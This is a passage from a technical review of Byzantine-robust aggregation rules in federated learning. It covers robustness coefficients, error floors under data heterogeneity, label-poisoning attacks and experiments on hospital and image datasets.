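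On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with very uneven label mixes ($\alpha = 0.3$) and six attackers, the older rules averaged 41.2% accuracy on their own, 54.2% with nearest-neighbour mixing, 70.8% with reweighting and 73.9% with both. These are averages over four rules, five attacks and all of training. Bucketing made no difference, presumably because with so many attackers the server can't safely use groups larger than one. With milder differences ($\alpha = 3$), reweighting helped much less, raising accuracy from 64.7% to 75.8%.

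Nearest-neighbour mixing sometimes does better than reweighting. With only two attackers and $\alpha = 0.3$, it scored 79.4% on Fashion-MNIST, against 78.0% for reweighting. The gap was wider on shopping records with 100 classes, at 69.6% against 63.2%. One likely reason is that, under reweighting, a party with one or two records of a class gives them very large weights, which makes its updates noisy.

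The method also needs the parties' label counts, unless the agreed mix comes from elsewhere, and attackers can lie about theirs. When they did, the 70.8% fell to 64.9%. The method also can't help a hospital whose patients or diagnostic criteria differ from those of the other hospitals, because their updates would still disagree after reweighting.

### Tests on real hospital data

Most of these experiments divided a standard dataset among 20 or more equal parties. Malkani instead tested the rules on medical data that really came from four to six hospitals, regions or clinics, using simple models. The table shows performance when the server guards against one attacker but none is present, and every party counts equally. The breast cancer figures are C-indices, which measure how often a model correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer. The skin figures are accuracies averaged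 over the types of lesion.

| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin images, 6 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | too few parties | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Multi-Krum | too few parties | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

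Centred clipping scored close to or above averaging, as it did in the MNIST test without attackers. Krum came last on both datasets where it could run, although on MNIST it had lost less accuracy than the two medians. The median's effect ranged from a loss of 5.3 points on skin images to a gain of 1.9 on heart disease, so a result from one group of hospitals does not reliably predict the result for another.

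These rules reduce a party's influence when its updates are unusual, so even a large, well-run hospital can lose influence. On the heart disease data, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients had between a half and two thirds of an equal share. On the skin images, the largest centre had 53.4% of the training images, but the median gave it about half of an equal share because its updates were the furthest from the others. The smallest centre gained, with accuracy on its own patients rising from 76.6% to 91.3% under the geometric median.

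One correction is to weight parties by their number of records, as plain averaging in federated learning normally does. On skin images, this raised the accuracy of averaging from 49.6% to 54.8%. Even unweighted centred clipping scored 5.4 points below weighted averaging.

However, weighting the robust rules is risky. The weighted median always falls within a party that holds more than half the records, so it returned the largest centre's update in every round. Accuracy at the second-largest centre fell from 74.3% to 43.1%, and the five smaller centres gained almost nothing from taking part. When the largest centre attacked, the server applied its malicious updates unchanged. Weighted centred clipping lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points without an attack, but it also failed when the largest centre attacked.

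Malkani also trained without the attacking party, to separate the harm done by such an attack from the loss of that party's honest data. Without this comparison, readers would attribute both losses to the defence. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted median lost 7.5 points because the centre's honest images were missing and only 3.8 because of the attack.

Some attacks also did not show up in the overall figures. On heart disease, one attacker sent updates about one standard deviation from the average of the honest updates. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points with the median but hardly changed with plain averaging.

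Malkani recommends either unweighted centred clipping or a rule that selects updates without regard to size, then weights the ones it keeps. On skin images, Multi-Krum with weights added this way scored 52.7% without an attack, only 2.1 points below weighted averaging. But it gave one of the six centres no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served centre fell from 48.8% to 39.8%.

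## How the remaining error grows with the differences between parties

In the federated experiments so far, most robust rules lost more accuracy as the parties' data became more different, though some lost much less than others. In the worst case, no rule can avoid this loss entirely. If there are attackers and the honest parties' data would produce different models, some error remains however long training runs. Theorists have worked out how this remaining error grows with the number of attackers and with the differences between parties.

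### How far a rule can miss the honest average

The server would like to know the average of the honest updates. Let $b$ be the actual number of attackers among $n$ parties. An aggregation rule $R$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for any updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-b$ parties,

$$\|R(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\leq\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-b}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2$$

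where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average update in $S$. If the parties in $S$ are the honest ones, the rule's squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced this definition. The inequality must hold for every possible $S$ because the server doesn't know who is honest.

If the attacker among the five hospitals that sent 2, 4, 5, 8 and 40 is the one that sent 40, the honest average is 4.75 and the median, 5, misses it by only 0.25. If the attacker is the hospital that sent 2, the honest average is 14.25 and the median misses it by 9.25, mostly because an honest hospital sent 40. The variance of those four honest updates is 223, so the median's $\kappa$ is at least $9.25^2/223 = 0.38$.

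No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $b/(n-2b)$. Suppose nine of ten hospitals send 0 and the tenth sends 1. If the tenth is the attacker, the honest updates have no variance, so the rule must return exactly 0. But if the attacker is one of the other nine, the honest average is 1/9 and the variance is 8/81. The rule still returns 0, so its squared error is 1/81, an eighth of the variance. $\kappa$ must therefore be at least 1/8, which is the formula's value for $n=10$ and $b=1$.

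The coefficients proved for actual rules are much larger than the least possible $\kappa$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists them with their constants. With one attacker among 20 parties, the least possible $\kappa$ is 0.056, while the proved values are 0.35 for the trimmed mean, 4.5 for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, and 6.3 for Krum. The true values may be lower. For Krum and the medians, the proved $\kappa$ doesn't approach zero even when attackers are a tiny share of the parties. Nearest-neighbour mixing corrects this by changing the coefficient to at most $\frac{8b}{n-b}(\kappa+1)$, which lowers the medians' proved value from 4.5 to 2.3 in the 20-party case.

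### What G and B measure

The variance of the honest updates depends on the parties' data and on the current model. Let $\ell_i$ be honest party $i$'s loss, $\ell$ the honest parties' average loss, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The honest parties have $(G,B)$ gradient dissimilarity if, for every $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{n-b}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)-\nabla \ell(\theta)\|^2 \;\leq\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla \ell(\theta)\|^2$$

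At the best shared model, the average gradient is zero and only $G^2$ remains on the right, so $G$ captures how much the parties differ in which model best fits their data. $B$ captures differences in the size of their gradients, which matter most when the shared model is far from the best one.

Linear regression with plenty of records shows the difference between $G$ and $B$. If hospitals have the same mix of patients but the true relationship between measurements and outcome differs, their gradients differ by the same amount at every model, so $G$ is positive and $B$ is zero. If the relationship is the same but the patients differ, every hospital's gradient is zero at the same model, but some hospitals have larger gradients than others at other models, so $G$ is zero and $B$ is positive.

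$B$ is large when only a few honest parties have data on something the model has to learn. Suppose one in five honest hospitals has carriers of a certain gene variant, and the model has a parameter for the variant's effect. If the gradient for this parameter is $g$ at each of those hospitals and zero at the others, the average is $g/5$. The variance is $\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{4}{5}\,g^2$, which is four times the squared average, so $B^2 = 4$. In general, if a share $p$ of the honest hospitals have carriers, $B^2 = (1-p)/p$.

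Earlier analyses mostly used $G$ alone. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust Distributed Learning* that $G$ alone is not enough even for linear regression, where the differences between gradients can grow without limit as the model moves away from the best one. For convex losses, they derive a value of $B^2$ from the ratio between the largest curvature of any party's loss and the smallest curvature of the average loss. A ratio of only 2.5 gives $B^2 = 4$, although the formula may overstate $B$.

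### Where training stops improving

Suppose every honest party computes its gradient on all its records, and the server moves the model by $R/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is an upper limit on the curvature of $\ell$. In each round, the honest parties' loss then falls by at least

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\left(\|\nabla\ell\|^2 - \|R-\nabla\ell\|^2\right)$$

The second term is the rule's squared error, which is at most $\kappa\,(G^2 + B^2\|\nabla\ell\|^2)$. The loss is therefore certain to fall as long as

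$$\|\nabla\ell\|^2 \;>\; \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

Below this level, the rule's error can cancel any further progress. The right-hand side is the error floor, and it exists only if $\kappa B^2 < 1$. Otherwise the rule's error can be as large as the gradient, and training is not guaranteed to improve the model. Even with a guarantee, the proved speed of training falls by the factor $1-\kappa B^2$. It is an open question whether any method could avoid this slowdown.

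In practice, parties usually compute gradients on small random batches of records, which adds noise. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) show in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that the floor then has a second part of order $\kappa\sigma^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If each party sends a running average of its recent gradients (momentum), the second part disappears, but the part due to heterogeneity remains.

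"Of order" means that the formula omits constants, which can be large. For example, Ruan and colleagues' detailed theorem for momentum has $56\kappa$ in place of $\kappa$ and applies only if $\kappa B^2$ is below 1/56.

### Why the floor is unavoidable

Ruan and colleagues construct a case with two honest hospitals and no attacker, in which the rule's permitted error alone keeps the model away from the optimum. The model has one parameter $x$, and the hospitals' losses are

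$$\ell_1 = \frac{\mu+\delta}{2}x^2 + \varepsilon x \qquad\qquad \ell_2 = \frac{\mu-\delta}{2}x^2 - \varepsilon x$$

Their average is $\mu x^2/2$, so the best model is $x=0$. The gradients are $\mu x + (\delta x+\varepsilon)$ and $\mu x - (\delta x+\varepsilon)$. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ may miss their average by $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times $|\delta x + \varepsilon|$. Ruan and colleagues choose a rule that always does so in the same direction, and returns

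$$R = \mu x - \sqrt{\kappa}\,(\delta x+\varepsilon)$$

Training settles where $R = 0$, at $x = \sqrt{\kappa}\,\varepsilon/(\mu-\sqrt{\kappa}\,\delta)$. The server believes that it has found the optimum, but the true squared gradient there is

$$\mu^2x^2 = \frac{\kappa\varepsilon^2}{(1-\sqrt{\kappa}\,\delta/\mu)^2}$$

Ruan and colleagues set $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ to fixed multiples of $B\mu$ and $G$. With $\delta = \sqrt{\kappa}B^2\mu$ and $\varepsilon = G\sqrt{1-\kappa B^2}$ instead, the losses still satisfy the dissimilarity condition, and the expression equals $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ exactly. So no proof that relies only on $\kappa$, $G$ and $B$ can guarantee a lower floor. A particular rule might still leave less error than this formula gives for its $\kappa$, because few rules would err in the same direction every time.

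Allouah and colleagues prove a limit that covers every method, including ones that don't use an aggregation rule. They divide the parties into two groups of $b$ and a middle group of $n-2b$. One group of $b$ has its lowest loss at some distant model $z$, and all the other parties have theirs at 0. Either group of $b$ could be the attackers, and the server sees the same updates in both cases. If the group that favors $z$ is honest, the best model lies between 0 and $z$, and otherwise it is 0, so any single answer is wrong in at least one case. This is again the problem of telling the honest gene link from the planted one, with the middle group as possible tie-breakers. But the middle group helps less when its losses are flatter, and a larger $B$ allows flatter losses.

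The resulting lower bound on the squared gradient is

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{b}{n-(2+B^2)\,b}\cdot G^2$$

which is a quarter of the floor for a rule with the least possible $\kappa$. It applies only if the attackers' share $b/n$ is below the breakdown point,

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

At or above this share, the error can be arbitrarily large. The breakdown point is the familiar one half when $B=0$, a quarter when $B^2=2$, and a tenth when $B^2=8$.

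In the gene example, substituting $B^2 = (1-p)/p$ turns the condition into $b < p\,(n-b)$, which means there must be fewer attackers than honest hospitals with carriers. An equal number of attackers could report the opposite effect, and the remaining hospitals would have no carrier records to show which reports are right. The information that makes an unusual hospital valuable to the group is therefore the hardest to protect. If only one honest hospital has carriers, a single attacker is enough to remove the guarantee.

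### An example with 20 parties

Take 20 parties with $B^2 = 4$, and suppose the server has a rule with the least possible $\kappa$. The table omits constants.

| Attackers | Least $\kappa$ | $\kappa B^2$ | Floor on the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.22 | 0.07 $G^2$ |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.25 $G^2$ |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0.86 | 1.5 $G^2$ |
| 4 | 0.333 | 1.33 | no guarantee |

The error floor with three attackers is 21 times the floor with one, and with four there is no finite floor. For a group near its breakdown point, a slight increase in attackers could therefore turn acceptable results into useless ones.

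The table is also optimistic because it uses the least $\kappa$, and Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that reaches it. The trimmed mean's proved value for one attacker is 0.35, which gives $\kappa B^2 = 1.4$. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover even one attacker here, though training may still work.

### The cost of assuming too many attackers

The server rarely knows how many attackers there are, but many rules require it to choose a number $f$ of attackers to tolerate. Chen and colleagues study what happens when $f$ differs from the true number $b$. If $f$ is too low, the result can be arbitrarily bad. For example, a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end still includes a huge value if two attackers each send one.

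If $f$ is too high, the rule stays safe but becomes less accurate. Its coefficient can't be lower than

$$\frac{f}{n-b-f}$$

even when there are fewer attackers than it expects. Suppose a server prepares for three attackers among 20 hospitals, 17 send 0 and three send 1. The three might be attackers, so the rule must return 0. If all 20 hospitals are honest, the right answer is 0.15, and the rule has ignored three honest parties. Chen and colleagues prove that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit, so the limit has the right form, although the constant is large.

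Substituting this coefficient into the formula for the floor gives the following multiples of $G^2$ for 20 parties with $B^2=4$.

| Attackers assumed | None present | 1 present | 2 present | 3 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

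In this theory, the "none present" column comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to the defence. A server that prepares for three attackers but meets none still has 40% of the floor it would have with three. Preparing for four removes the guarantee even if every party is honest.

The two medians have no setting for $f$, so the server can't make them less conservative. In the values that Chen and colleagues collect, the coefficients with 20 parties and no attackers are 0.82 for the coordinate-wise median and 1 for the geometric median. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end has a coefficient of 0.05. These values are consistent with the large losses of both medians in the earlier MNIST test without attackers.

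Researchers give conflicting advice about choosing $f$. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping it as close to the true number as possible without going below it. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the truncated-quadratic rule, suggest that a server in doubt can assume the largest number its rule can resist, which is just under half of the parties, though they acknowledge that this increases the error. Their suggestion is reasonable when the parties' data are similar, but when the data differ a lot, the table suggests that it would add far more error than a realistic estimate would.

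### When the floor disappears

The floor is zero when $G=0$, which happens when one model minimises every honest party's loss. Attackers then have no conflict between honest parties to exploit at the optimum. Hospitals that see different patients but agree on every diagnosis could meet this condition if the model is flexible enough to fit them all. Hospitals with different diagnostic criteria can't meet it with one model.

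Even when $G = 0$, the guarantee still requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$, so hospitals with very different patients may be unable to resist more than a few attackers. The losses are also measured on the training records. A large neural network may fit all of these by memorising them, which makes $G$ close to zero without making the model accurate for new patients. Many models may fit the honest records equally well, and attackers can still influence which one training produces.

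### How the differences change during training

$G$ and $B$ are fixed constants that must hold for every possible model, but training visits only some models. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, calculate the differences that actually arise as training proceeds. In their linear model, each honest party has its own true coefficients and computes its gradient on $\tau$ new records in every round. The variance of the honest gradients, averaged over the rounds, has three parts:

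- The average squared distance between the parties' true coefficients, which plays the role of $G^2$ and doesn't shrink.
- A part proportional to the squared average gradient, as in the term with $B^2$. It falls as the model improves, and its coefficient shrinks roughly as $1/\tau$.
- Noise in the outcomes, which also shrinks roughly as $1/\tau$.

With enough new records per round, the condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ is no longer a separate restriction, and any fixed $\kappa$ works as long as fewer than half of the parties are attackers. Toso and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear regression.

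This doesn't contradict the breakdown point, because the theory excludes the differences that make $B$ large. In the linear case, the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variances for every party, and in the nonlinear case, all parties have the same distribution of inputs, so only sampling error is left in $B$. The theory doesn't cover, for example, a hospital that is the only one with carriers of a gene variant.

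The requirement for new records in every round is also hard to meet. A hospital with 2,000 records could use only 20 per round over 100 rounds of training. Toso and colleagues leave the usual case, in which parties reuse the same records, to future work.

### From gradient size to accuracy

These results limit the size of a gradient, whereas the base-rate bound for party-independent predictions limits error rates directly. Under an extra condition on the shape of the loss, a small gradient implies a loss close to the minimum, but this doesn't convert into a number of accuracy points because two models with the same loss can make different numbers of mistakes. The gradient is also an average over honest parties, so it may be small while one party's gradient is large. A backdoor may also hardly affect the honest parties' loss.

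The limits describe worst cases, so experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy real attacks remove. Wang and colleagues repeated their MNIST test, with six attackers among 20 parties, while varying the share of data sorted by label. The table shows accuracy under two of the attacks they tested, false labels and updates that are reversed and enlarged.

| Rule and attack | 50% sorted | 60% sorted | 70% sorted |
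|---|---|---|---|
| Median, false labels | 94.6% | 92.9% | 90.2% |
| Median, reversed updates | 86.8% | 52.8% | 9.2% |
| Trimmed mean, false labels | 92.9% | 91.8% | 88.1% |
| Trimmed mean, reversed updates | 75.4% | 75.0% | 15.5% |
| Truncated-quadratic, false labels | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Truncated-quadratic, reversed updates | 96.4% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

The median and the trimmed mean collapse within a narrow range of heterogeneity when updates are reversed, as expected from the theory near a breakdown point, but lose only four to five points of accuracy over the same range when labels are false. False labels are closer to what a hospital could do by altering its records, so worst-case limits may greatly overstate the damage from that kind of data poisoning.

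In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues tested the rules on very uneven data, with four attackers among 17 parties. Training without attackers reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks.

| Rule | On its own | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
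| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing helped every rule, but even the best remained 19 points below training without attackers. These figures are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so they overstate what a real server would achieve, since it couldn't determine when to stop.

Allouah and colleagues went further in *Robust Distributed Learning* and gave each of ten honest parties only one kind of digit. Four rules with nearest-neighbour mixing all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the parties. Theory based on $G$ alone puts the limit at a half, so $B$ helps to explain why the rules failed at a smaller share. In a linear regression test, their formula followed the general shape of the measured error. But when attackers exceeded a quarter of the parties, it predicted an error greater than the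 loss before training, which is too high to be a useful forecast.

Ruan and colleagues also tested defensive aggregation rules on 17 parties without any attack. When the parties' data were similar but the batches were small, momentum brought accuracy close to that of plain averaging. When the data differed greatly, accuracy stayed below that of plain averaging with or without momentum, even with larger batches. This is direct evidence that differences between the parties' data cause some of the defence's accuracy loss, and that reducing noise won't remove that part.

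$\kappa$ alone is not enough to choose a rule. Wang and colleagues prove the same $\kappa$ for centred clipping and for their truncated-quadratic rule, about 14 when 30% of the parties are attackers. That is far too high for a useful guarantee when the parties' data differ. Yet in their MNIST tests, of the two, only the truncated-quadratic rule withstood every attack.

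## When plain averaging beats robust rules

The worst-case error floors apply to attackers who can send any update. A hospital that runs the agreed training code but enters false diagnoses has much less power. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) proves that plain averaging can have a better guarantee than robust rules against such attackers if the honest parties' data differ enough. The journal version (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose title adds *on Distributed Heterogeneous Data*, extends the proof to training on random batches of records.

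In their setting, a poisoned party can change any share of its labels, but its inputs are genuine and it follows the training procedure exactly. Their example is a spam filter that hackers attack by marking spam as legitimate mail.

### How far false labels can push an update

The analysis compares two distances. With $\tilde\ell_j$ for the loss of poisoned party $j$ on its false labels, they are

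$$\xi = \max_{i\ \text{honest},\ \theta}\|\nabla\ell_i(\theta)-\nabla\ell(\theta)\| \qquad\qquad A = \max_{j\ \text{poisoned},\ \theta}\|\nabla\tilde\ell_j(\theta)-\nabla\ell(\theta)\|$$

The spread $\xi$ is similar to $G$, but it measures how much the most unusual honest party differs instead of the typical difference between parties. The disturbance $A$ measures how far a poisoned party's gradient can lie from the honest average.

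A Byzantine party can make $A$ as large as it likes, but false labels can't. This is easiest to see in softmax regression, a simple classifier that computes a score $\theta_k \cdot x$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. For a record with inputs $x$ and label $y$, the part of the gradient that belongs to class $k$ is

$$-\left(\mathbf{1}[y=k]-p_k\right)x$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 for the record's own label and 0 for the others. Changing the label affects only two of these parts, the old label's and the new one's, and moves each by $x$. The whole gradient therefore moves by exactly $\sqrt{2}\,\|x\|$, whatever the current model is. An attacker who could also change $x$ would have no such limit.

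Peng and colleagues prove that $A \leq 2\sqrt{K}\,m$ when inputs are never negative, as with pixel values, where $K$ is the number of classes and $m$ is the length of the longest average input at any party. The same bound holds for $\xi$, with $m$ taken over only the honest parties.

They also prove a lower limit on $\xi$ for the extreme case in which each honest party has a class to itself. With nine honest parties and ten classes, $\xi$ is at least $\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{9}{10}\,m = 0.8m$, while $A$ is at most $6.3m$. If the parties' inputs are of similar size, $A$ is at most about eight times $\xi$, and the two are of the same order. This is because an honest hospital with only diabetic patients already pushes the model towards predicting diabetes for everyone, and false labels can't produce an update much more extreme than that.

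There is no such proof for neural networks, but in Peng and colleagues' training runs $A$ stayed bounded for them too, and $\xi$ rose close to $A$ when each party held data from only one class.

### Why the average has a low error floor

Let $\delta = b/n$ be the share of parties that are poisoned. When the server averages all $n$ gradients, the differences between honest parties cancel out, and the result misses the honest average by

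$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ \text{poisoned}}\left(\nabla\tilde\ell_j-\nabla\ell\right)$$

Each term has length at most $A$, so the error is at most $\delta A$. By the same argument as for the earlier error floor, the loss keeps falling until the squared gradient reaches $\delta^2A^2$. Differences between honest parties don't appear in this formula, and the floor is zero if nobody poisons anything.

A robust rule's guarantee depends on $\xi$ instead. If the rule's output is always within $\rho$ times the distance from the honest average to the farthest honest update, measured from that average, its floor is $\rho^2\xi^2$. This floor doesn't shrink when the false labels are few or harmless. Peng and colleagues prove that $\rho$ can't be below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when a fraction $\delta$ of the parties, up to a third, is poisoned. With one poisoned party among ten, the lower limit is 0.125, compared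 with 0.1 for averaging. With three, it is 0.75, compared with 0.3.

Averaging has the better guarantee when $A/\xi < \rho/\delta$. With one poisoned party among ten, its guarantee is better than that of a rule with the least possible $\rho$ only if $A$ is less than $1.25\xi$. Peng and colleagues prove a $\rho$ of 1.125 for the trimmed mean, which raises the threshold to about $11\xi$. If the parties' data are alike, $\xi$ is close to zero and the robust rule has the better guarantee.

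To show that no method can do much better than averaging, they use two cases that look identical to the server. Nine hospitals' data favor one model and the tenth's favor another. Either the tenth is poisoned, or it is honest and one of the nine is poisoned. The honest average gradients in the two cases differ by $\delta\min(A,\xi)$, so any method that doesn't know which parties to trust must miss at least one of them by half that distance. This gives a lower limit of

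$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$$

on the squared gradient, averaged over training. When $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the floor for averaging is within a factor of eight of this limit. Peng and colleagues call averaging "order-optimal" because the factor doesn't grow with the number of poisoned parties. The trimmed mean's bound, by contrast, grows without limit as that number approaches half.

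### Accuracy with one poisoned party among ten

Peng and colleagues tested this with ten parties, one of which replaced each digit label $y$ with $9-y$. They compared averaging with centred clipping, the trimmed mean, FABA and LFighter. FABA repeatedly discards the update farthest from the average of those that remain. LFighter, designed to counter false labels, groups the updates into clusters and discards the smaller, denser ones. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural network on MNIST. As before, a lower $\alpha$ means more uneven label mixes.

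| $\alpha$ | Poisoner's labels flipped | Averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| 5 | all | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1% | 92.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | none | 94.3% | 93.0% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
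| 0.03 | 80% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 78.7% |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

The rows with no flipped labels show how much accuracy is lost by using a defence instead of plain averaging when there is no attack. The loss was at most 0.6 points at $\alpha = 5$, but at $\alpha = 0.01$ it ranged from 2.9 points for centred clipping to 14.5 for the trimmed mean. In the most uneven setting, the trimmed mean was less accurate without an attack than averaging was when the poisoner had flipped every label.

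Robust rules clearly beat averaging in some of the intermediate settings. When the poisoner flipped all of its labels, FABA and LFighter were 11 points ahead of averaging at $\alpha = 0.1$, and LFighter was still 11 points ahead at 0.03. But at 0.03 LFighter did much worse when the poisoner flipped only 80% of its labels, presumably because an update based partly on correct labels is harder to recognise as poisoned.

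An attacker can choose how many labels to flip, so a fairer comparison uses each rule's lowest accuracy across all the shares of flipped labels tested, which were multiples of 20%. By that measure, LFighter beat averaging by 8 points at $\alpha = 0.1$, tied with it at 0.03 and lost by 6 points at 0.01. Averaging therefore does have an advantage, but it beats a good specialised rule only when the data are very uneven.

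Peng and colleagues also gave each party images from just one class, both on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Averaging then did best, including when the poisoner changed each label to the one the current model gave the lowest probability. It generally still did best with two or three poisoned parties. Every method did worse than training without an attack, but part of that gap was unavoidable because the poisoner held all the training images of its class, so the model could not learn that class from the honest parties.

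When the parties' data were alike, averaging was visibly the least accurate method for softmax regression, as the theory predicts for a small $\xi$.

### Networks without a server

Parties can also train without a server by exchanging models with their neighbours in a network. Each party trains its model on its own data, then combines it with the models it receives. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared robust rules in such networks with a weighted average whose weights give every party the same total influence on the network.

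In the researchers' opening example, ten parties each hold images of one MNIST digit, and one party flips its labels. In a densely connected network, the weighted average was about as accurate as five robust rules. The researchers then used a fan-shaped network, which links the poisoner to all nine honest parties but links the honest parties to each other only in a chain. In this network, the robust rules lost much of their accuracy and became less accurate than the weighted average.

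This is because a robust rule works separately in each neighbourhood. A party at the end of the chain combines its own model with one honest neighbour's and the poisoner's, so a third of its inputs are poisoned, although only one party in ten is a poisoner. When $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the error floor for the best rules in a broad class is proportional to the square of the largest local share of poisoned inputs. For the weighted average, it is proportional to the square of the overall share of poisoners. In the fan, these squares are 1/9 and 1/100.

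Peng and colleagues identify three conditions under which the weighted average can win if the parties' data differ enough:

- The poisoned share of the whole network is smaller than the largest poisoned share in any honest party's neighbourhood.
- The honest parties are no longer connected to one another once the poisoned ones are removed.
- The links between honest parties are sparse, and some neighbourhoods have a high poisoned share.

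Tests with larger image models gave mostly similar results. On CIFAR-100, with ten classes per party, the weighted average was the most accurate method when the poisoner split the honest parties into two disconnected groups. On Tiny-ImageNet, in a densely connected network, it was slightly less accurate than a geometric-median rule when each party had its own classes, and less accurate than the robust rules when the parties' data were similar.

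### Attacks outside the guarantee

These results mainly concern untargeted attacks, which aim to make the model worse overall. A label attack on a small group of patients can succeed without moving the average gradient much. In the earlier example, one of ten hospitals relabels its carriers of a gene variant. If carriers are a tenth of its patients, at most 1% of all records change, so the honest parties' average loss may hardly rise.

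Averaging also fails against planted backdoors, as it did in the phishing test. It did well against attackers who only copied an honest party, but it has no protection against arbitrary updates.

Attackers who can invent whole records are also more dangerous than those who can change only labels. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, studied parties whose entire datasets may be false. For a class of well-behaved losses, they proved that the unavoidable error is of the same order as when attackers can send arbitrary updates, and that a trimmed mean with momentum achieves an error of that order. Robust rules are therefore not excessive against attackers who can invent whole records.

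The same paper considers an attacker who tampers with a fixed share of every party's records. The unavoidable error then depends on how much records vary within a party, not on how much the parties differ. When hospitals differ a lot, corrupting every record at one hospital in ten is therefore worse than corrupting a tenth of the records at each hospital.

Other work warns against treating data poisoning as mild. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that poisoned data can reproduce any attack on the updates in certain systems that train a personalised model for each party. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports that small amounts of poisoned data can ruin a model's general accuracy. Researchers had thought this required malicious updates, except in simple convex models.

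### Matching the defence to what a party can corrupt

How much accuracy to give up for a defence depends on what a dishonest party could do without it. In the most uneven MNIST setting, the trimmed mean lost 14.5 points without an attack, while flipping every label lowered plain averaging's accuracy by only 9.5 points. If parties can change only labels and the main concern is overall accuracy, the trimmed mean is a poor choice there. If a party could send arbitrary updates, that loss might be acceptable, because averaging could then produce a useless model.

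A group can also limit what its members can corrupt. In pooled training, the server runs the agreed code itself, so a hospital can affect the model only through its records. Federated learning could come close to this with trusted hardware, where each hospital would run the training code in a protected part of its processor that signs a statement identifying the program that produced the update. The server would reject unsigned updates, which would block reversed, enlarged or copied ones as long as the hardware is secure. Each hospital could also send a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset before training, so it couldn't change its labels between rounds.

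Theory supports confining attackers to fixed data, even if they can falsify all of it. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model's loss on any record can change when one honest training record is replaced. A small change guarantees that accuracy on the training data carries over to new data. With $b$ attackers among $n$ parties, convex losses and a near-optimal robust rule, poisoned data adds on the order of $b/(n-b)$ to this change, while arbitrary updates can add $\sqrt{b/(n-2b)}$ when at least a third of the parties are attackers. For four attackers among ten parties, these are 0.67 and 1.41, before constants. In the proof, attackers who can send arbitrary updates notice the replaced record during training and switch to very different updates, which parties with fixed datasets can't do. It remains unproved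 whether the gap is as large with fewer attackers.

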